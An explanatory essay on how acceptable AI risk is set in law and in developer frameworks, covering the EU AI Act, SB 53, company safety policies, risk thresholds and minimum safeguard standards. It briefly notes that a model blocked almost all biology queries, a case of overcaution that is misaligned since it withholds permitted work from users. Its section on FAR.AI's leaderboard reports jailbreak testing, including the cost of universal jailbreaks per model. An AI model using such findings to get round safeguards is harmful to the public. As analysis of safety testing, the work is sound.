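EU law requires the residual risk of some AI systems to be acceptable, and California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Neither has set a numeric limit on AI risk, and in both places the company that builds the system is the first to decide how much is acceptable.

### Article 9 of the EU's AI Act

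The AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including some that employers and schools use. The European Commission's *Article 9*, as amended, describes a risk management process that continues for the system's whole life. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It then reduces them through design as far as is technically feasible, adds controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and gives customers information and sometimes training. ISO 14971, the medical device standard, follows nearly the same order.

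At the end of this process, the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges or what level is acceptable. The provider runs the process, so it makes the first judgment. For most stand-alone systems, it also checks its own compliance, though national authorities can challenge the result later.

Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants. Article 9 requires each to test its product against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. One company lets its software wrongly reject 2% of qualified applicants, and the other allows 10%. With 50,000 qualified applicants, the second product would wrongly reject 4,000 more people than the first. Both could say they had set a threshold, met it and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The law gives no figure, so a regulator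 who disagreed would have to argue that 10% was not appropriate to the product's purpose.

The Commission's original proposal required "any" residual risk to be judged acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called this approach unworkable and favoured amendments that would bring in reasonableness, costs and benefits, and guidance from regulators. Article 9 of the final Act covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. This makes the duty more practical, but a literal reading leaves out serious risks that no reasonable measure would reduce, for which an upper limit would matter most. Unlike British workplace law, Article 9 does not set such a limit or tell companies how to weigh the cost of a safeguard against its benefit.

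The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. That law came into force six days before the deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards first. Those standards may clarify the risk-management process without setting the acceptable level of risk, as ISO 14971 has done for medical devices.

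### The code of practice for the most capable models

Another part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough that they could do large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may choose another, and the Commission could start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, with powers that include recalling a model.

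Companies that sign the code must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. For each risk, the company defines its own "systemic risk tiers". These must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and they must include at least one tier that the company's model has not reached. The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is good enough. If a risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed and must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

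The code also requires a safety margin, which here means an allowance for error, not the band of blocked requests described earlier. The company must account for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after testing, that the tests underestimated its capabilities, or that attackers get around the safeguards.

The European Commission's code lets companies describe risks without numbers, for example as "moderate" or as unlikely with a high impact. Two companies could therefore use the same word for risks that differ a hundredfold.

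The code is still a stronger check than Article 9, because the company has to show a regulator its reasoning. Before release, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies accepting the risk, describes what would invalidate that justification, and explains how the company made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. The AI Office can then question the criteria as well as the result, though its review starts from criteria that the company wrote.

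### American rules

*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts the European approach with American reliance on voluntary guidelines. The best-known of these, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to bear in pursuit of its goals. This makes sense for guidance that both a hospital and a games company might use, but it also means that two hospitals can follow the framework and accept very different risks to their patients.

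California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is binding. According to Anthropic, which endorsed it, the law requires frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and it sets rules on incident reporting and whistleblowers. It exempts smaller companies and lets developers choose their own safety measures. Outsiders can now compare what a company does with what it said it would do, but they can't use the law to show that the company's standard was too lenient.

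### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Several developers published frameworks before any law required one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rely mainly on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given level of harm, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 50 people.

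The difference matters because the same capability can create very different risks. In an example with invented numbers, a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon by one in 1,000, and the developer can release it in three ways.

| Release | Harmful attempts per year | Share that safeguards stop | Expected extra attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted laboratories only | 0.01 | None | 1 in 100,000 |
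| Public chatbot with strong safeguards | 100 | 99% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Published weights, safeguards removed | 100 | None | 1 in 10 |

The model crosses the same capability threshold in every row, but the risk varies by a factor of 10,000. Only the release to vetted laboratories would meet a risk limit of 1 in 10,000.

Developers have a practical reason to prefer capability thresholds, because they can test what a model can do before release but have to guess how many people will try to misuse it. A capability threshold is a good way to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but developers can't use it to tell when those safeguards are strong enough.

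OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm but gives no acceptable frequency for it. The framework covers the risk that a model plays a material part in a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The UK Health and Safety Executive's criterion for major industrial sites also uses 50 deaths, but it adds a frequency of 1 in 5,000 per year. OpenAI's figures also leave out harm that happens to one person at a time, however large the total.

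OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher bar, counting harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI (2026) describes this older document as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as a way to meet legal requirements. Although their definitions of harm are far apart, both documents use the same wording for the point at which a model's help with biological weapons requires stronger safeguards. The definition of harm therefore seems to have little effect on when those safeguards begin.

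### Three company frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) cover many of the same dangers as OpenAI's documents. The table gives the main rules. OpenAI's come mostly from its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers stronger safeguards | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research | "Tracked" levels for significant harm and "critical" levels for severe harm |
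| What counts as sufficient | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Planned safeguards for each threshold, and benefits that justify the remaining risk | Residual risk at "an acceptable level", supported by a safety case at critical levels |
| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function" |
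| What a rival's release may change | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on three conditions | Anthropic may cite its low marginal risk, with extra disclosure and sometimes extra approval | Google may treat the rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to accept the risk |

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with High capability. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified safeguards for Critical capability, so its rule was to halt development of any model that reached that level. To allow for error, OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out.

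Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For biological weapons that already exist, it plans to keep filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It recommends a more demanding standard for the industry, that a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, in which it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

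When deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often similar misuse has happened. If a model reaches none of its capability levels, the company accepts it without further safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI team member, praises the new tracked levels because they start the process before a risk becomes severe. The review also notes that Google doesn't explain how "significant" harm from chemical or biological weapons differs from "severe" harm, who can block a release, or what happens when its teams disagree.

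OpenAI and Anthropic do better on that last point because outsiders at least know whom to hold responsible. But in all three companies, the people who accept the risk also run the business that gains from the release. Anthropic requires an outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a report both covers models that cross its threshold for automating AI research and omits information needed to judge the risk.

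### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed that unilateral commitment. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

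Anthropic's current policy describes a collective action problem. If four developers are about equally advanced and one stops for a year to build better safeguards, its customers move to the other three. Total risk may then hardly fall, and it may rise if those three are less careful. The developer that stopped also falls behind in safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

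The argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and would not slow down, and weaker if a pause would persuade regulators to act or give other companies a reason to stop too. Critics also worry that the change damages trust. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless. A promise to pause is useful mainly when a company has strong reasons not to pause, so a company that withdraws one because of competition gives outsiders a reason to discount its other promises.

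Anthropic kept two narrower commitments to delay, both for models that can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

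Neither covers a close race against even one competitor with weak safeguards. That is probably the most dangerous case, and it is the one the company had in mind when it changed the policy.

In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It paused in November, holding back new frontier models and delaying a training run, so removing its commitment to pause did not end pauses. But outsiders can no longer point to a rule that requires one, and Anthropic can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

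### Fixed baselines and marginal risk

For at least some thresholds, all three developers decide whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. For new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023. A dangerous model therefore still counts as dangerous after competitors release equally capable ones.

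Developers can also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable by looking at marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of available alternatives. Anthropic reasoned this way when it compared Fable 5's risks with those of models already on the market. This comparison makes sense when attackers can easily get an equally capable model with no safeguards.

The weakness of a marginal test is that small increases add up. Suppose the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and every developer follows the rule that a release may raise the existing risk by at most 10%. If each release uses the full allowance, the risk after *n* releases is

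*(1 / 10,000) × 1.1ⁿ*

Three developers that each release four models a year would make 12 releases in the first year and triple the risk. After three years and 36 releases, the risk would be about 1 in 320 per year, 31 times the original level, even though every release followed the rule. If the developers had instead agreed never to exceed twice the original risk, they would have had to stop at the eighth release.

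Judging models by their marginal risk can also leave no company responsible for harm. For example, two companies might offer equally dangerous, poorly protected models, which attackers use for a total of ten attacks a year. If either company withdrew its model, the attackers would switch to the other. Each company could then truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, even though attackers use the two models for ten attacks a year.

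The developers limit this reasoning to different degrees. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions discourage a race to the bottom but don't set a minimum level of protection. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attacks and the rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still meet the condition of being more protective.

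When risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on the argument that its own model adds little to it, the company must publish a comparison with competitors and describe the benefits of going ahead and its efforts to warn the public. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to disclose when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if its marginal risk is small. This makes a gradual rise in risk harder to overlook but doesn't prevent it. Google lists rivals' models as a factor it considers but attaches no comparable conditions.

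The EU code allows some comparisons too. A company has fewer obligations to outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The European Commission requires the reference model to predate the code or to have passed a full risk assessment. The company may ignore minor capability gains that don't materially increase the risk. These gains could add up if each new model became the reference for the next, although the full assessments should catch a large change. The code also exempts a model from its security requirements if a more capable one is free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

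### Why the frameworks give no number

None of the three companies says how much residual risk it accepts. OpenAI and Google refer to acceptable levels, and Anthropic refers to risks justified by benefits, but a reader can't tell whether any of them would accept a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe or only a 1 in a million chance. When Anthropic raised its assessment of its models' risk from "very low" to "low", outsiders couldn't tell whether the estimate had doubled or risen tenfold.

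The developers reply that the estimates are too uncertain. Google DeepMind writes that the science is still developing and that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. In February 2026 it also found that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research required more subjective judgment than it would like.

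If a company sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year and its experts' estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, managers who want to release the model can choose an optimistic estimate. The published number will then look like a measurement even though it is a guess.

But uncertainty is a better reason to withhold an exact estimate than to withhold a limit. A company can decide what probability of disaster it would accept before testing any model, because that is a value judgment. HSE published its limits while warning that accident estimates rest partly on judgment. A company that calls a risk acceptable must have some limit in mind, however vague. If it published that limit, outsiders could challenge both the limit and the estimate. With an allowance for error like the one in the EU code, the company in the example would use the pessimistic estimate and hold the model back.

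Even if a company published its limit, it would still be choosing that limit for people who never agreed to the risk. Researchers have proposed thresholds that would apply to every developer, and Anthropic itself thinks third parties should probably decide which safety arguments are adequate. For now, the EU's AI Office comes closest to that role for companies that release their models in Europe.

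## Proposals for a common risk limit or a common minimum of safeguards

Two kinds of proposal would replace each developer's judgment with a shared rule. A common risk limit would cap the probability of a given harm and let developers decide how to stay below it. A common minimum of safeguards would specify the protections every model must have, or the attacks it must withstand, so nobody would first have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

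### A limit on risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* gives an example of a risk limit, under which the chance that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that a company set a risk limit, use it to help decide which capabilities would be too dangerous, and then base most of its decisions on tests for those capabilities. If risk estimates become more reliable, the company could base more of its decisions directly on the limit.

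It makes sense to set a risk limit before choosing a capability threshold, even while risk estimates are poor. Without a limit in mind, a developer can't explain why the threshold isn't higher or lower.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. To help, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proposes thresholds for some of the risks in eight categories, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. They recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds because AI changes quickly and data are scarce.

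When the size of a harm is hard to measure, a limit can instead cap the probability of a specific event. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. People can object to a limit when it is stated as a number. At 10% a year, the chance of at least one such event in ten years is about 65%, which many people would find far too high.

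### From a risk limit to paired thresholds

Programmers and security engineers can't easily apply a limit like "less than 1% a year", so Campos and colleagues, from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, translate it into two things that a developer can measure. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking ability. A key control indicator shows how well the safeguards work, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. When the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator has to reach a matching level. If it can't, the developer has to stop development until it can.

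In one hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs level 3 protection against theft to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Fixing any two of the risk limit, the capability level and the safeguard strength determines the third.

A simple model shows how. Suppose *N* groups a year try to use an AI model for an attack that would do $500 million of damage. Each would succeed with probability *c* if nothing stopped it, and the safeguards miss a share *m* of the attempts. When the risk is small, the yearly chance of at least one success is about *N × c × m*. To keep it at or below a limit *T*, the developer needs

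*m ≤ T / (N × c)*

The table uses 200 groups and a limit of 1% a year. The link between test scores and successful attacks is invented.

| Score on the hacking test | Chance that an unhindered attempt succeeds | Yearly risk without safeguards | Largest share of attempts that safeguards may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | All of them |
| 60% | 1 in 2,000 | About 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 1 in 200 | About 63% | 1% |

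The last column applies to all the safeguards together, so a developer gets no credit for a second filter that misses the same requests as the first. If filters each missed 10% of harmful requests and shared a tenth of their failures, as in the earlier example, one filter would be enough for the model that scores 60%, but any number of them would fall slightly short for the model that scores 90%.

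The method's weakness is that *N* and *c* are uncertain. If each could be ten times higher or lower, two competent analysts could apply the same limit to a model that scores 60% and disagree about whether it needs safeguards that stop 99.9% of attempts or none at all. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it remains difficult to quantify how capabilities affect risk. They suggest structured surveys in which experts would identify, for instance, the hacking task a model must master before it raises a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Such a survey would improve on one company's guess by drawing on many experts, but its results would still be estimates.

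Applying the same limit to several companies creates another problem. Campos and colleagues compare a risk limit to a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities, with a larger share for cyberattacks if it wants a model that is good at programming. But they define the limit as the total risk society will accept from AI systems. If five developers each posed an independent 1% annual risk of an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be about 4.9% a year. Keeping the total at 1% would leave each developer about 0.2%, and someone would have to decide how much to reserve for future companies.

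### FAR.AI's minimum standard

A minimum of safeguards avoids these estimates, but it requires some way to tell whether a safeguard is good enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare between models, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, offered a partial answer with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, set out version 1.0:

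- The standard covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.
- It includes a set of common jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and ways of combining them.
- A model fails if any known or easily discovered attack of this kind can reliably get usable help from it.
- Attacks that adapt to the model's replies are left for later versions.

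The standard doesn't require any particular safety layers. Timm and colleagues separately recommend monitoring the model's hidden reasoning, reading its internal signals with probes, filtering inputs and outputs independently, and training the model to put the developer's rules above a user's instructions. They also tell developers to test combinations of attacks, since a model that resists two attacks individually may fail when they are combined.

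Every defence a developer needs to meet the standard is already public and in use at other companies. FAR.AI can therefore call a failing model substandard without knowing how likely an attack is, much as Britain's HSE can enforce good practice without a calculation. A model that passes has met only a low standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, suggests that governments could make the standard a condition for buying AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test more closely.

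### Two models held and two broke for under $300

To assess existing models, FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks on four of them in mid-July. Of these attacks, 1,000 were selected at random and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of the 72 harmful requests in any one of five subject areas. The cost is the average amount an attacker with FAR.AI's software would spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

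| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The difference between the two pairs is far too large to be due to chance. About 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with none of those on Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks, so the difference isn't limited to the latest releases. Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks than its predecessor under random search, which shows that safeguards don't automatically improve with each new model. Timm and colleagues credit the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences.

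The zero results are less conclusive than the high ones. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 random attacks is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.3%. There are over 100 million possible combinations, so 300,000 of them could still work. Amazon's researchers had also jailbroken Fable 5 the month before, although Anthropic had since added a classifier for that technique.

The automatic grading probably missed some jailbreaks too. When Timm and colleagues compared it with human judgments, it had missed 23.6% of the successful attacks, and 33% of those in biology. If these errors were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only 67% on average and wouldn't count as universal. The expert's attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but finding none is weak evidence that Grok 4.5 is safe in biology.

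FAR.AI's announcement says that the $58 attack on Grok extracted harmful information in every area tested. The technical report supports a narrower claim because it counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one area. It also does not assess whether the answers were accurate or gave an attacker anything new. Some of these findings might therefore get the lowest rating on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which starts from what a jailbreak adds to existing tools.

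### What a minimum standard rewards

Any common standard will shape what developers build, including in unintended ways. A rule requiring a certain number of layers would be the easiest to enforce but also the easiest to satisfy with duplicates. A second filter of the same kind would count as much as a different kind of layer, although it would add far less protection. Deciding what counts as a layer is also difficult. For example, pre-release testing, which GovAI includes among current safeguards, informs decisions about release and design but doesn't stop a harmful request.

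FAR.AI avoids rewarding duplicates because it tests what the whole system lets through. A developer could still tune its filters to the listed attacks and remain weak against others. FAR.AI has kept some attacks secret and plans to revise the standard, which should help. A regulator would need to do the same, with a new set of secret attacks for each round of testing.

A bigger omission is the burden on users. FAR.AI's comparison uses only harmful requests, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would get a perfect score in chemistry. When FAR.AI tested Fable 5, Anthropic was in fact still blocking almost all biology queries, and it relaxed the filter only in August. The strict filter probably doesn't fully explain Fable 5's resistance to the attacks, since the older Opus 4.8 also resisted them. But a standard that ignores false blocks gives developers no reason to avoid them.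 Publishing the share of harmless requests that each model refuses, including requests from biologists and security staff, would show how much its safeguards burden users.

The best argument for a common minimum is that an attacker stopped by one model can try another. Suppose an attacker tries four equally capable models, whose safeguards independently stop 99%, 99%, 60% and 40% of such attackers. The attacker has about a 76.5% chance of getting through at least one. If one of the two strongest safeguards improves from 99% to 99.9%, the chance falls only to 76.3%. If the two weakest both improve to 95%, it falls to 11.5%. Past a certain point, money spent on the strongest safeguards does much less good than a rule that brings the weakest ones up to an ordinary level.

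That calculation fails if one of the options is a capable model with downloadable weights, because users can remove its safeguards. A minimum standard for hosted models would then mostly inconvenience attackers who lack the skill or equipment to run the open model themselves. Governments would need different measures for open models, such as a pre-release decision on whether to publish the weights.

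### Hazard levels and limits on capability

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the protections required for AI in the United States depend on how dangerous the system is, as they do for hazardous material at nuclear sites and biology laboratories. The text doesn't identify who wrote or backed it. The news outlet NOTUS carried it in a newsletter on 17 November, which shows that it was circulating but not how much political support it had.

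Under the plan, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. The agencies would check them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners based inside the companies would have full access to models and facilities to test whether the safeguards match the risk. The examiners would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. Defence contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties.

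The proposal contains no levels and no list of safeguards, so it leaves the hardest part to the agencies. A pathogen's danger is easier to classify than a model's, because a model can gain abilities when someone connects it to new tools. The risk also depends on how the developer releases the model, so levels based on capability alone would be too strict for release to a vetted laboratory or too lenient for a public release.

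Setting safeguards by hazard level also requires a judgment about acceptable risk. If the agencies decided that a certain level required safeguards that stop 99% of attacks, they would be accepting that the other 1% would succeed. They could do this without stating a probability, which makes agreement easier and the decision harder to challenge.

In China, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also includes an appendix on principles for grading AI safety risks. If the United States and China both adopted risk levels, they could compare their definitions even without agreeing on a single limit.

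OpenAI has proposed a common limit on AI capability rather than on risk. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures on this measure and offered to cooperate, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Even a perfect measure would not settle which safeguards are adequate at each limit.

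### Disagreements that evidence could narrow

Part of the disagreement is about facts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%, because some respondents gave much higher estimates than most. People whose estimates differ this much would choose different safeguards even if they agreed on the risk limit.

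Better data would help most with frequent events. Developers could publish how many people try to misuse their models, how long red-teamers take to get past safeguards, and how often blocked users turn to another model. They could also describe failures in the same terms. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks, modelled on the one security engineers use for software flaws. With shared ratings, a regulator could compare companies by the severity of their failures as well as the number.

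It will take much longer to learn the chance of a rare catastrophe from experience. Ten years without one would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to about 26% a year, assuming the risk stayed constant. By then the AI models in use would have changed many times. Estimates for such events will still depend on risk models like the one in the table above, and on judgment about their inputs.

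Evidence can also settle some disputes about baselines. People can test whether a jailbroken model helps attackers more than existing tools do, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report, but a test can't show whether existing tools are the right comparison. Koessler and colleagues suggest a limit on the increase in risk a system causes, while Campos and colleagues limit the total risk from AI. Models can each stay within a limit on increases and together exceed a limit on the total, as in the earlier example of repeated 10% increases. No experiment can show which kind of limit is right, because the disagreement is about whether developers should answer for the risk each of them adds or for the risk they create together.

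### Disagreements about values

Harms from AI have no common unit. Campos and colleagues suggest measuring cyber risks in money and biological risks in casualties so that a regulator need not put a price on life, but any pair of limits implies one. A 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage is an expected loss of $5 million a year. The earlier example of a risk threshold, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 50 people, is an expected loss of 0.005 lives a year. If both limits were equally strict, they would value a life at $1 billion, hundreds of times the figure in HSE's checklist. That could be reasonable, since people may dread a biological attack far more than the expected number of deaths would suggest, but a regulator who sets both limits should know what they imply. Other harms are harder to compare, because a teenager's privacy or an adult's access to a novelist's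 tool has no agreed value in money or deaths.

Who gains and who loses matters as much as the totals. For example, a model's medical advice could save 1,000 lives a year in the country that hosts it, while the model also creates a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 50,000 people around the world. On average, it would save 500 more lives a year than it took. But most of the people at risk from the epidemic would get none of the medical benefit, and nobody would have asked for their consent. Someone who counts only lives would release the model, while someone who thinks that people may not impose such a risk on strangers without their consent would not, even if the two agreed on every number.

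Surveys of the public give some guidance on these questions, but they don't set a limit. Research by Liu and colleagues on driverless cars suggests that people want machines to be much safer than the average person before they broadly accept them. If that carries over to other uses of AI, a test such as "no worse than a human" would be too lenient for many people. It may not, since people can picture a car crash and a robotaxi's benefits far more easily than the consequences of a jailbreak. The survey of AI researchers doesn't help, because it covered what they expected to happen, not what they would tolerate. Two researchers who both estimate a 5% chance of disaster can disagree completely about whether to continue. Even with a good survey of tolerance, someone would still have to set a rule that also applied to people who disagreed with the majority.

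### Competition and the right to decide

A common rule would reduce the competitive disadvantage that Anthropic says it would face if it paused alone, so some developers might accept a strict limit if their rivals did too. But each company would also benefit from a rule it already meets. Judging by the July results, FAR.AI's standard would require nothing new of Anthropic or OpenAI, while Google and the developer of Grok would have to strengthen their safeguards.

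OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours "establishing consensus safeguards today" and strengthening the rules as capabilities grow. Starting with what most developers accept is probably the fastest way to get a minimum standard. But it is a poor way to set a risk limit, because a limit set by consensus can't be much stricter than the least willing developer will accept, and that developer may be the one that most needs a limit.

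Few of the proposals would leave the final decision to companies. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as having the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. Campos and colleagues agree, citing aviation as a precedent. Until a regulator sets a limit for AI, they want developers to publish their own limits and consult the public. In September 2026, the American advocacy group ARI and allies including FAR.AI and Consumer Reports asked the US Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards (ARI 2026). Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models and a discussion of whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits. But Microsoft also wants governments to build on standards already emerging in industry, which would give companies considerable influence over the starting point.

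The remaining dispute is about which public body should decide and how much power it should have. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals now before the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before every release of an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. None of the three would override stricter state laws, so a national limit might not be the only one in the country.

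In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) puts the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules. The cross-party committee of MPs says that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks to accept. It also notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could set a limit for models sold in Britain, but a pathogen or malware made with a model sold elsewhere could still reach people in Britain.
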